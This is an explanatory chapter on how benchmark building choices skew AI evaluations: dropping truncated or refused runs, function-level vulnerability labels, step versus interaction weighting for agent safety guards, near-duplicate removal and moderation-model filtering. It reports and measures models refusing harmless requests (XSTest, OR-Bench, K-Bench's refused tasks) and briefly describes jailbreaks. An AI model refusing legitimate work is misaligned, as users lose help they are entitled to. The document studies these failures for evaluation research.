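K-Bench shows how much that decision can affect results. Brueckner and colleagues took the first messages of 178 real user sessions and had nine models carry out each request with the same software. Three judge models then decided whether the scientist who sent the request would be satisfied without any follow-up. Of the 1,602 runs, 258 had truncated transcripts. A majority of the judges expected the scientist to be satisfied in none of those runs, compared with 47.4% of the runs that ended normally.

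A builder might treat truncated runs as technical failures and drop them. Since none of these runs succeeded, dropping them would reduce the number of runs but not the number of successes. The success rate would rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − t), where t is the share of truncated runs. Two of the three lowest-ranked models would more than double their success rates. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had truncated transcripts in 64.6% of its runs, would improve by a factor of 2.8, and Muse Spark 1.2, with 52.8%, by a factor of 2.1. The four best models had at most 3.9% and would gain almost nothing.

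The K-Bench data don't support the objection that the full count is unfair to models with small context windows. Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both have windows of about a million tokens, but Gemini had no truncated runs. Gemma 4, with a quarter of that window, had 7.9%. The models differed in how quickly they used up the space. The judges noted unproductive, repetitive tool use in 30.5% of their assessments of Muse Spark, compared with 5.1% overall. A different harness, such as one that saves intermediate results, might still allow some of these runs to finish, so the rates describe each model in combination with this software.

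Brueckner and colleagues did drop failures caused by safety refusals. They drew 200 sessions but kept only the 178 that all nine models ran, because several models had refused some requests. Every model's average therefore covers the same tasks, but refusing a legitimate request doesn't lower a model's score.

A limit on response length can affect models just as unevenly. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, examined PrimeVul, a dataset for detecting flaws in code. Its standard settings allow 1,024 tokens per response, and GPT-5.2 reached that limit before giving a verdict in 19.3% of cases. With 4,096 tokens the share fell to 0.6%, but DeepSeek-R1 still gave no verdict in 11.0%. But the effect on the final score was small. On 90 pairs of functions, GPT-5.2 got 6.7% right with 1,024 tokens and 8.9% with 32,768, a difference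 that could easily be chance.

### Functions without their programs

Chunking raises a different problem, because the builder has to decide what counts as one item. In research on *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker can exploit, the item is usually a function, a named block of code that does one job. Risse and colleagues found that 88% of 81 papers from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024 asked models to decide whether a single function is vulnerable. Functions are short enough for small models and easy for software to extract. A typical dataset starts from a recorded change to a program, called a commit, that repaired a vulnerability. The builders split the program into functions and label as vulnerable every function that the commit changed. Splitting code this way also produces many duplicates.

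Often nobody can tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable. In one example, a function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. If that number is zero, the program crashes. But the code that calls the function may already rule out zero, in which case there is no vulnerability, and the function looks the same either way.

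To measure how common this is, Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled as vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Only 151 of the 300 were the source of a vulnerability. Many of the others had changed only because of the repair. If a repair adds a parameter to one function, for example, every function that calls it must be edited too. For all 151 real vulnerabilities, the two researchers needed information from outside the function to confirm the flaw, usually about its inputs or the other functions it calls. They agreed on this judgement in 98% of cases. They also took 90 functions labelled as secure and, for 82 of them, were able to invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

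Nearly all of these are therefore faulty items. The standard is strict, however, because a careful reviewer might well want to flag an unchecked division even if another part of the program prevents the crash. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a survey in which function-level evaluation still dominates, notes that a detector of this kind can rank functions for inspection. This is useful but narrower than finding vulnerabilities, and a benchmark for it would need answer keys that record which functions deserve a closer look.

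If the functions don't contain the answer, models must get their high scores some other way. Most of these papers report *F1*, which combines the precision and recall of a model's flags in one number:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier whose only input was how often each word occurs in a function. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published system had 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best had 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best system. So at least two of the datasets contain cues that allow a high score without understanding the code, though this doesn't prove that the published systems relied on them.

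A model can also raise its F1 by flagging more functions. If half of the functions are vulnerable and a model flags every function, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on six sets of pairs, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the repaired one. Across the 42 combinations of model and set, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions (0.86) and only weakly with how many pairs it got right (0.16). No model got more than about a quarter of the pairs right on any set.

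The functions do carry some information, though. When Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of open models, it ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 78% of pairs of similar length. The signal it used tracks the code that a repair adds, so the classifier may detect repairs rather than vulnerabilities.

### Giving the context back

Newer datasets address parts of this problem. PrimeVul accepts only commits that change a single function, which avoids many wrong labels but doesn't supply the missing context. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a Linux driver function in PrimeVul that just releases a lock. It looks correct and is vulnerable only because other code may call it when no lock exists.

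Researchers took surrounding code from the original programs and attached it to 23,904 functions from PrimeVul and two similar datasets. The added code includes 187,170 functions that the labelled ones call. With this raw context, two small models did slightly worse in all six comparisons, by up to 3.2 percentage points. The models could read only 1,024 tokens, so benchmark builders who include more code with each function may hit the length limit again. A more elaborate system, which selects the relevant context and trains a model to reason about it, raised the best accuracy on PrimeVul from 55.2% to 67.8%.

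*VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger unit, pairing each commit that introduced a vulnerability with the whole program at that point, which an agent can explore. The team audited 307 candidates and kept 111. The most common fault was a label that pointed to the last commit to edit a line rather than the one that made it dangerous. For each remaining item, an annotator marked the code a reader needs to recognise the flaw.

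This made it possible to measure how much a model misses when the unit is narrow. GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 27.0% of attempts when it saw only the change, and in 75.1% when it also saw the marked code. The second figure may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.5 was one of two models that proposed which code to mark, although the annotator reviewed every proposal. The larger unit also left the benchmark with only 111 items. At that size, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about nine points in either direction, so the benchmark can't distinguish models with similar scores.

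*VulnGym* (2026) also uses whole programs and records where each flaw is, what causes it and how the program reaches it, so that a correct guess isn't enough. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) keeps the function as the unit but has the model explain under what conditions the function would be vulnerable, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The evaluation counts how many of these findings a reviewer has to examine, on average, before confirming a known vulnerability.

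### Steps and whole interactions

Safety benchmarks for agents involve a similar choice. A *guard* is a model that checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. To test guards, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, had several models carry out harmful and harmless requests from AgentHarm, an existing benchmark, and split the records into 731 steps to form AgentHarm-Traj. Each step is one planned use of a tool, which the guard sees along with the request and everything that happened before. The guard therefore has the context that the function datasets leave out, but splitting the records creates a problem with how much each one counts.

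The labels come largely from the request. Every step of a harmless request is labeled safe. In a harmful request, steps that use an explicitly harmful tool are labeled unsafe, and all other steps, such as an ordinary web search, are labeled "potentially unsafe". The strict version of the test counts both as unsafe, so every step of a harmful request has the same label. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found 16 groups of steps in which the same tool call, with the same inputs, is labeled both safe and unsafe.

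Harmful requests also lead to longer records. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted 72 harmful interactions with an average of 7.29 steps and 125 harmless ones with an average of 1.65. Most of the interactions are harmless, but 525 of the 731 steps (72%) are unsafe. Labeling every step unsafe therefore gives a precision of 0.72, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.836. Mou and colleagues tested eight guards on these steps, and four had a lower F1.

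The team's own model, TS-Guard, performed best of the eight. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated its results so that every interaction has the same weight, regardless of its number of steps. They also report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsafe steps that the guard catches and the share of safe steps that it lets through. The table also includes the F1 of a rule that labels everything unsafe. When interactions are weighted equally, that F1 is 0.535, because 72 of the 197 interactions are harmful.

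| What counts equally | F1 if everything is "unsafe" | F1 of TS-Guard | Balanced accuracy of TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.754 |
| Each interaction | 0.535 | 0.719 | 0.776 |

The guard's F1 falls sharply while its balanced accuracy rises slightly, although its decisions are the same in both rows. The published figures imply that TS-Guard catches about 97% of what is unsafe with either weighting. It lets through 54% of safe steps when steps count equally and 58% when interactions do. But weighting interactions equally raises the share of harmless cases from 28% to 63%, so false alarms count for more and precision drops from 0.84 to 0.57. The guard still has some value at the lower F1, because its lead over the simple rule grows from 0.07 to 0.18. When steps count equally, it blocks nearly half of all safe steps, which the higher F1 doesn't reflect.

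The better weighting depends on the claim. Counting steps shows how often a guard judges a single tool call correctly, provided the mix of calls resembles real use, while counting interactions is better for estimating how many users the guard will obstruct. Neither average is quite right if the guard ends the whole task at its first alarm, because a single alarm is then enough to stop a harmful task or ruin a harmless one. In that case, the evaluation should record whether the guard raised any alarm during the interaction.

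The number of interactions is somewhat uncertain. In 57 of the 72 harmful interactions, but in none of the harmless ones, several steps have the same identification number. Mou and colleagues used three models to produce these records, so some of the "interactions" may be several runs of the same request under one label. If so, there are more than 72 harmful interactions, their average length is less than 7.29 steps, and equal weighting gives each of them too little influence.

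## Removing duplicates

Text from the web contains many copies, and splitting programs or records into small units produces more. If the copies stay in a benchmark, its score rests on fewer independent tests than it has items. If a copy of a test item is also in the training data, a model can answer from memory. Builders therefore often remove *near-duplicates*, items whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. But the usual software measures similarity by counting shared words, so it can treat two requests as near-duplicates even when they need opposite responses.

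### How software finds copies

The simplest tool is a *hash function* such as MD5, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts get the same code, so the software keeps a list of codes and drops any text whose code is already on it. But a single extra space changes the code. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined DiverseVul, a dataset whose builders had removed duplicates by hashing. They found that 3.3% of the vulnerable functions in its test data still had a copy in the training data, mainly because the copies differed in spacing. For their own dataset, PrimeVul, they removed spaces, tabs and line breaks before hashing.

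Finding copies with small edits requires a measure of similarity, most often the Jaccard measure of shared words. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) compared functions by their sequences of five tokens rather than by single words, so the order of the code mattered too.

Comparing every pair of texts in a large collection is slow. In the invented example, the 150,000 forum posts left before duplicate removal form about 11 billion pairs. Builders often use *MinHash* instead, which finds likely duplicates without comparing every pair. The software puts all the words in the collection in a random order and records which of each text's words comes first. For any two texts, each distinct word found in either one is equally likely to come first. Their records match exactly when both texts contain that first word, so the chance of a match equals their Jaccard similarity, s.

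The software repeats this with many random orders, say 100, and divides each text's 100 records into b bands of r records. It compares two texts only if all r records match in at least one band. A single band matches with probability s^r, and all b bands fail to match with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so

P(compared) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of five records each, the chances are:

| Similarity s | Chance that the pair is compared |
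|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |

These settings almost never miss a pair with a similarity of 0.8, and they skip nearly all unrelated pairs. But they also match 80% of pairs at 0.6, so the software should then calculate the actual similarity of each matched pair and apply the threshold. A builder who instead treats every match as a duplicate will drop one text from each of those 0.6 pairs, even if the stated threshold is 0.8.

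MinHash is also used on safety prompts. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) pooled harmful prompts from seven public sources and kept about 43,000 after removing near-duplicates with MinHash and applying other filters.

Word overlap misses paraphrases. "How do I pick a lock" and "ways to open a door without its key" share only one of 13 different words. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Software usually compares the lists by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings catches many paraphrases, but a threshold of 0.9 has no fixed meaning, because another embedding model may give the same pair a different value. Opposite requests about the same subject can also have similar embeddings.

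### When one word changes the answer

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They wrote 250 safe prompts, then edited them slightly to create 200 contrasting unsafe ones. For example, they contrasted "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, with "kill a person".

These two phrases share two of five different words ("kill" and "a"), which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.4. In full questions that both begin with "How do I", they share five of eight, or 0.625. A duplicate filter would drop one of the questions at any threshold up to 0.625, so the usual thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 would keep both. ROUGE-L, which counts matching words in the same order, gives 0.77, so a threshold of 0.7 on that measure would drop one.

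Longer prompts are at greater risk. If a text has n different words and the edit replaces one of them with a new word, the Jaccard similarity is

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

This reaches 0.8 when n is nine, so a threshold of 0.8 breaks up every such pair with nine or more different words. If the edit only adds a word, such as "not", the similarity is n / (n + 1), which reaches 0.8 with just four words. Comparing sequences of five words keeps more of these pairs, because replacing one word in the middle of a text changes five sequences. The similarity then reaches 0.8 only once each text is about 49 words long. The choice of unit can therefore matter more than a small change in the threshold.

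On XSTest, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and 99.5% of the unsafe ones. Mistral 7B without a system prompt fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts and 23.5% of the unsafe ones. If a duplicate filter dropped the safe half of each pair, Llama 2 would look almost perfect, and if it dropped the unsafe half, Mistral would look almost perfect. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to models reacting to single words such as "kill". Detecting this requires prompts that contain the same words but differ in meaning, and a duplicate filter is most likely to remove those prompts.

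Code has the same problem, since a repair may change only a line or two. *VulCoCo* (2025), a tool that searches for copies of vulnerable functions, wrongly flagged 15 copies of functions that programmers had already repaired. In each case, the vulnerable and repaired originals differed by only one or two lines. For PrimeVul's paired test, Ding and colleagues accepted only vulnerable and repaired versions that share at least 80% of their text. A near-duplicate filter with a threshold of 0.8 could break up most of these pairs.

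### Chains and the copy that stays

Similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose a pool contains these four questions:

- how do I pick a door lock
- how do I pick a car lock
- how do I open a car lock
- how do I open a car window

Each question differs from the next by one word, which gives a similarity of 0.75, but the first and last have a similarity of only 0.4. With a threshold of 0.7, software that follows the chain from each question to the next puts all four in one group and keeps only one. Software that goes down the list and compares each question only with those it has already kept would keep the first and third. Following chains can also make a larger pool produce a smaller benchmark, because a new question may link two separate groups.

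*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) saved time by treating files linked by a chain of matches as duplicates, and reports that this didn't reduce accuracy. A check of 100 random pairs from each of two datasets found no false matches. But the pairs were whole source files, and the tool ignored any file with fewer than 20 names and fixed values. Many safety prompts are shorter than that, so the check provides little evidence of how well the method works for them.

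The builder also has to decide which copy to keep. The easiest rule is to keep the first one in the file. If the file lists unsafe prompts before safe ones, every contrast pair above the threshold loses its safe half, and the benchmark ends up with too few safe prompts. Choosing at random avoids this imbalance but still breaks up the pairs.

Copies sometimes have different labels, and deleting one of them hides the conflict. Ding and colleagues found functions in BigVul that appear twice, once as vulnerable and once as safe. For their dataset, VulSpot, Ouchebara and Dupont kept the copy with the earliest publication date but marked 4,682 functions whose copies had conflicting labels, so users can leave these functions out or check their labels. Typically, the labels conflicted because a programmer had later undone a repair, or because someone had copied the vulnerable function elsewhere before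 the repair.

### Copies that stay in the test

When copies remain, a score looks more precise than it is. Suppose a benchmark has n items in groups of m similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two items in the same group. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With 500 items in groups of five and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 500 / 4.2, or about 119. If a model gets 80% of the items right, the usual 95% margin of error for 500 items is 3.5 points, but the real margin is about 7.2. A five-point lead over another model might then be due to chance.

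Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, are near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. HarmBench, another such collection, had 16% duplicates at a threshold of 0.85, compared with 3.5% in an equally large sample of GSM8K's maths problems. These figures don't give the effective sample size, which also depends on ρ and therefore on how models respond. Röttger and colleagues tried to avoid repetition when they wrote XSTest, because earlier research had linked similar test cases to unstable scores. For example, each of their prompts about words with two meanings tests a different double meaning.

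Copies also shift the score itself if some requests have more copies than others. Allamanis writes the measured score as a weighted average:

measured score = (1 − d) · score on distinct items + d · score on surplus copies

Here d is the share of items that are surplus copies. Suppose a benchmark has 400 distinct harmful requests and 100 surplus copies, so d is 0.2. A model that refuses 70% of the distinct requests and all of the surplus copies scores 76%.

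Similar wording doesn't always mean a high ρ. The two halves of a contrast pair have opposite correct answers, so a model that gives both the same verdict gets one right and one wrong. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of 68 models gave the same verdict to a vulnerable function and its repaired version more often than chance would predict. The correlation between correct answers within a pair can therefore be negative. When it is, the formula gives an effective sample size larger than n, so by this measure the pairs aren't redundant even though their texts are nearly the same.

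Some repetition may also belong in the benchmark. If one question in twenty on a forum is about a forgotten password, a benchmark of what users typically experience should include the same share. According to Allamanis, whether to remove duplicates depends on the data that a tool will encounter in use. Code completion mostly helps with new code, since programmers paste copies instead of typing them. But a tool that restores readable names in compressed web code will repeatedly encounter the same popular libraries.

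### Copies in code datasets

Programmers copy a lot of code, and duplicates are best documented in code datasets. Allamanis examined ten collections whose builders had already tried to remove exact copies. Extra copies still made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of each collection. To measure how duplicates affect test results, Allamanis trained models on data with duplicates and tested them twice, once on all the test files and once without those that had near-copies in the training data.

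| Task in JavaScript | Accuracy with copies | Accuracy without copies |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Predict the next token, names only | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Predict fixed pieces of text (a different model) | 43.9% | 25.6% |
| Suggest names for variables | 55.0% | 34.4% |

Accuracy fell most for names and fixed text, which are hard to guess but easy to remember. Larger versions of the same model also gained more from duplicates, which can make a large model's lead over a small one look larger than it is.

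Builders can also create duplicates when they process the data. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) examines systems that shorten and simplify functions before passing them to a model. *Slicing* keeps only the lines connected to a risky operation, such as releasing memory. Renaming replaces the programmer's names with placeholders such as VAR1 and FUNC1. Two functions that differ only in their names and in the deleted lines then become identical. If one was vulnerable and the other safe, the dataset now contains the same text with conflicting labels.

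In a dataset from the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system, slicing and renaming raised the share of duplicates from 0.6% to about 26%. In another from the programs FFmpeg and QEMU, the share rose from 0.2% to between 20% and 22%. The share was over 60% in older datasets with simpler, partly artificial code. A builder who removes duplicates before slicing and renaming will miss nearly all of them.

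Ding and colleagues later found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes had exact copies in the training data. PrimeVul has none. The team also split PrimeVul by date, so that models train on older code and are tested on newer code, and kept all functions from the same commit together.

Scores on PrimeVul were much lower than on BigVul. StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 68.26% when the team trained and tested it on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. People often quote that figure, but it reflects a change of dataset between training and testing. When the team trained and tested StarCoder2 on PrimeVul, it scored 18.05%.

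Even the smaller drop can't be attributed to duplication alone, because PrimeVul also has more accurate labels and a lower share of vulnerable functions, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. *Two Views, One Fix* (2026), a study of automated repair, found that splitting PrimeVul by date strongly changes the mix of weakness types between training and test data. A model may therefore do worse because it has seen few examples of a weakness rather than because it can no longer rely on copies.

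On PrimeVul's pairs, StarCoder2 got only 2.3% right. Cichoń and Dmitruk report between 7% and 18% for seven later models, including 8% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing because the models usually give both functions the same verdict. *VulTriage* (2026) reports that its system, which supplies extra information about the code, got 147 of 435 pairs right (34%). *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) then tested that system with a range of language models and found an average of 12%. The best system in that comparison averaged 20%.

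*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) combined seven datasets and reduced 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions to 100,745. Only 22,767 of the removed pairs were repeats of other pairs, nearly all of them in CVEfixes, where they made up 54% of the data. In another 180,241 pairs, mostly from BigVul, the two versions were identical apart from spacing. These pairs are faulty rather than duplicates, so the two-thirds reduction greatly overstates the amount of duplication in the datasets.

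Removing duplicates within each dataset can still leave overlap between datasets. About 70% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities also appear in DiverseVul, one of its sources. A model trained on DiverseVul and tested on PrimeVul would therefore be tested partly on its training data.

Li, Bui and colleagues built a test, BenchVul, that doesn't overlap with any of the training data. A model trained on BigVul scored 0.776 on BigVul's own test data and 0.519 on BenchVul. But a model trained on the team's cleaned dataset, TitanVul, scored 0.584 on TitanVul's own test data and 0.767 on BenchVul. The test sets may also differ in difficulty, so neither difference shows the effect of duplicates alone.

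A study of *secrets*, such as passwords left in code, comes closer to isolating it. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) found that 69.3% of the 97,479 samples in SecretBench have an exact copy of their surrounding code elsewhere in the dataset, and another 8.7% are near-duplicates. They tested four models on a subset and scored them with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

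In Soltaniani and Ghafari's tests, the weakest model, a random forest, fell from 0.89 on the original data to 0.77 without exact copies and 0.65 on samples with no near-duplicates. The strongest, GraphCodeBERT, fell from 0.97 to 0.92 and then 0.90. GraphCodeBERT stayed ahead, but the gap between the two tripled. The training data also changed between tests, which may explain part of the drop. Allamanis had found the opposite pattern, with copies helping the more powerful models most, so there is no simple rule for correcting a score.

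### Linking copies instead of deleting them

Builders can keep near-duplicates in a benchmark without letting them dominate the score. Allamanis suggests giving each of c copies a weight of 1/c, so that the group counts as much as a single item.

For VulSpot, Ouchebara and Dupont removed exact copies but gave near-duplicates a shared group number. In the C and C++ part of the dataset, 46,708 functions belong to 20,864 groups. When they split the data by date, they excluded a function from the validation or test data if an earlier split contained a member of its group. Vulnerable functions and their repairs come from the same commit, so they stay together and can still serve as contrast pairs.

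The group numbers also show how much data leaks between the training and test sets in an ordinary split. When the team assigned functions to the two sets at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training data, and for 50% the near-duplicate was the function's own repaired version. Assigning whole commits at random reduced the share with a near-duplicate to 16%. Ouchebara and Dupont point out that near-duplicates also appear on both sides of PrimeVul's split by date, because its builders removed only copies that are identical apart from formatting.

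VulSpot's rule reduces the figure to zero but excludes 4,517 functions from the validation and test data. The test therefore covers only functions without a close match in older code. That suits a claim about finding new vulnerabilities, but a security team must also handle old ones copied into new projects, and a detector may do better on those.

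## Filtering by rules and fixed classifiers

A pool without duplicates can still contain spam, fragments, text in the wrong language and material that the builders don't want to publish. Builders remove these with rules about length, language or forbidden words, and with classifiers such as toxicity scorers and *moderation models*, which classify requests and responses as safe or unsafe. All these filters depend only on the text, unlike filters that keep only the questions that chosen models get wrong.

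If a filter makes more mistakes on one group of texts than on another, it changes the mix of what remains as well as the amount, even though it applies the same rule to every text.

### Length and language

Simple rules can remove most of a web collection. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a training corpus whose builders dropped about 50% of documents because they weren't in English and 24% of the rest for low quality, which left 38%. They also rejected pages by web address, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a list of suspicious words, without considering the pages' content.

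Safety researchers use similar rules. In *Chain of Risk*, Li and colleagues pooled harmful prompts from seven sources and removed those that were empty, non-English, extremely short or excessively long. They wanted to exclude malformed inputs and prompts whose length would make the models' responses or the judges' scores unreliable. Their description of the dataset doesn't give the length limits or the number of prompts each rule removed, so readers can't calculate what share of the intended population is missing.

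The seven sources include *jailbreaks*, prompts that hide a harmful request in a role-play or another framing to get past a model's safety training. The framing adds text, so an upper length limit probably removes more jailbreaks than direct requests. Li and colleagues also built a second test from four other sources to check whether their results hold for unfamiliar prompts. But they filtered those sources the same way, so the second test also lacks long and non-English prompts and can't measure how models respond to them.

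### The word list in C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web text from 2019 that developers used to train early language models. Its builders dropped documents with fewer than five sentences and kept only text that a language detector rated as English with a probability of at least 0.99. They also removed every document that contained any word from a public list of obscene words, which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Although C4 isn't a benchmark, it shows what a word list does, because *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions filtered with and without the list.

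The word list reduced the corpus from 395 million to 365 million documents, a loss of 8%, but it cut the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest. One listed word is enough to remove a document, and longer documents are more likely to contain one, so a word list removes long documents more often than short ones.

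Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The team also used a model trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The word list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

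These differences are large, but the removal rates imply that African American English was already rare before the builders applied the word list, at about 0.11% of the text compared with 0.07% of the finished C4. Most of the shortage must come from the original web pages, the other filters or the dialect model, which may misjudge web pages because it learned from tweets. Replacing the word list would help, but African American English would still be very rare in the corpus.

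### How unequal errors change the mix

Suppose a team wants to build a benchmark of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Its pool contains 2,000 harmless requests, of which 1,000 are plainly worded and 1,000 use alarming words, as in "How do I kill a Python process?" Three moderation models check each request, and the team keeps only those that all three approve. Each moderation model wrongly flags 10% of the plain requests and 40% of the alarming ones.

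If the moderators' errors are independent, a plain request passes all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and an alarming one with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The benchmark then has 729 plain and 216 alarming requests, so alarming requests fall from half of the pool to 23% of the benchmark. Each additional moderator would reduce the ratio of alarming to plain requests by another third.

This also changes scores. A model that refuses 2% of the plain requests and 30% of the alarming ones refuses 16% of the pool. It refuses only 8.4% of the benchmark, even if the alarming requests that passed the filter are as hard as the ones that didn't.

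In practice, moderators often make the same mistakes because developers train them on similar data. If their errors are identical, the second and third moderators remove nothing that the first didn't, and 60% of the alarming requests pass. In an intermediate case, the three moderators share one verdict half of the time and err independently the other half, so the correlation between any two is 0.5. The table also shows what happens if two approvals out of three are enough.

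| Rule | Plain requests kept | Alarming requests kept | Alarming share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve, independent errors | 729 | 216 | 23% |
| All three approve, correlation of 0.5 | 815 | 408 | 33% |
| All three approve, identical errors | 900 | 600 | 40% |
| Two of three approve, independent errors | 972 | 648 | 40% |

Correlated errors remove fewer requests, but the bias they cause can be harder to correct. If the moderators err at random within each group, the 216 remaining alarming requests are a random sample of the original 1,000, so the team can score the two groups separately and average the two scores equally. If all three moderators reject every request that contains the word "kill", weighting can't correct the bias because none of those requests remain.

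A majority vote keeps more of the hard requests but also lets through more that really are harmful. The team has to choose between excluding more hard requests and including more faulty ones.

### The vote behind OR-Bench

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench*, a benchmark of 80,000 harmless requests that models might refuse. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five requests that only sound harmful. Some of the rewritten requests were still harmful, so they used GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to check them all. They kept a request if at least two of the three models classified it as safe.

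When a request failed the vote, Mistral 7B, a small model without safety moderation, answered it, and the moderators judged the answer. If the answer was safe, the request went into the benchmark. Cui and colleagues added this second check because the moderators could wrongly flag a request because of a single word, such as a question about which methods of stock trading are illegal. Both the majority vote and the second check reduce the loss of alarming requests.

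However, Mistral, a small model, may give a vague or useless answer to a harmful request, and the request then counts as safe because of that answer. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports many unsafe prompts labeled "safe" in OR-Bench. Either the vote or the second chance could have produced these labels.

Cui and colleagues estimate that such errors are rare. They compared the moderators' joint verdict on 100 requests with those of three paid workers and one of the paper's authors, and took the majority of all five as the truth. By this measure, the moderators wrongly flagged 4% of safe requests and approved 16% of harmful ones. If 10% of the candidates are harmful, the share of harmful requests among those approved is

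(0.10 × 0.16) / (0.10 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.96) = 1.8%

The 16% figure is based on very little data. The published percentages imply that the moderators approved four of the sample's 25 harmful requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%. Cui and colleagues say that fewer than 10% of the candidates were harmful. If the share was 25%, as in this sample, the result would be 5.3%. In a more reassuring later check, two experts read 1,319 of the hardest requests, and at least one of them flagged 38 (2.9%), most of which proved difficult rather than unsafe.

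A perfect model, which refuses only harmful requests, would appear to refuse 1.8% of the "safe" ones, because that share is actually harmful. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 0.9%, but it also answered 38% of the requests in OR-Bench's separate harmful set. When refusal rates are this low, a lower rate doesn't show that a model is better at telling safe requests from harmful ones.

Builders still use this method. For *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models that take audio input refuse harmless queries, several language models voted on whether each item was harmless.

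### RealToxicityPrompts and the Perspective API

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a language model continues web text with insults, threats or other toxic language. The researchers built it with the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of this scale, because a simple random sample of web text would have contained little toxic language. They then used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. In the main test, a model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and the same API scores them.

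Gehman and colleagues note that tools like the API overestimate the toxicity of texts in African American English and of harmless statements such as "I'm a gay man". Some sentences may be in the top quarter for that reason. The team judged 100 texts written by GPT-2 and agreed with the API on 80% of them. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) reports a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64 on chatbot responses, so nearly half of the responses that the API marked as toxic weren't. The paper still treats the API as accurate enough for its purposes.

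Jigsaw also kept retraining the model behind the API, often without announcing it. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, scored the same sentences again. The even spread had disappeared:

| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
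| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts (those scoring above 0.5) fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives 49%.

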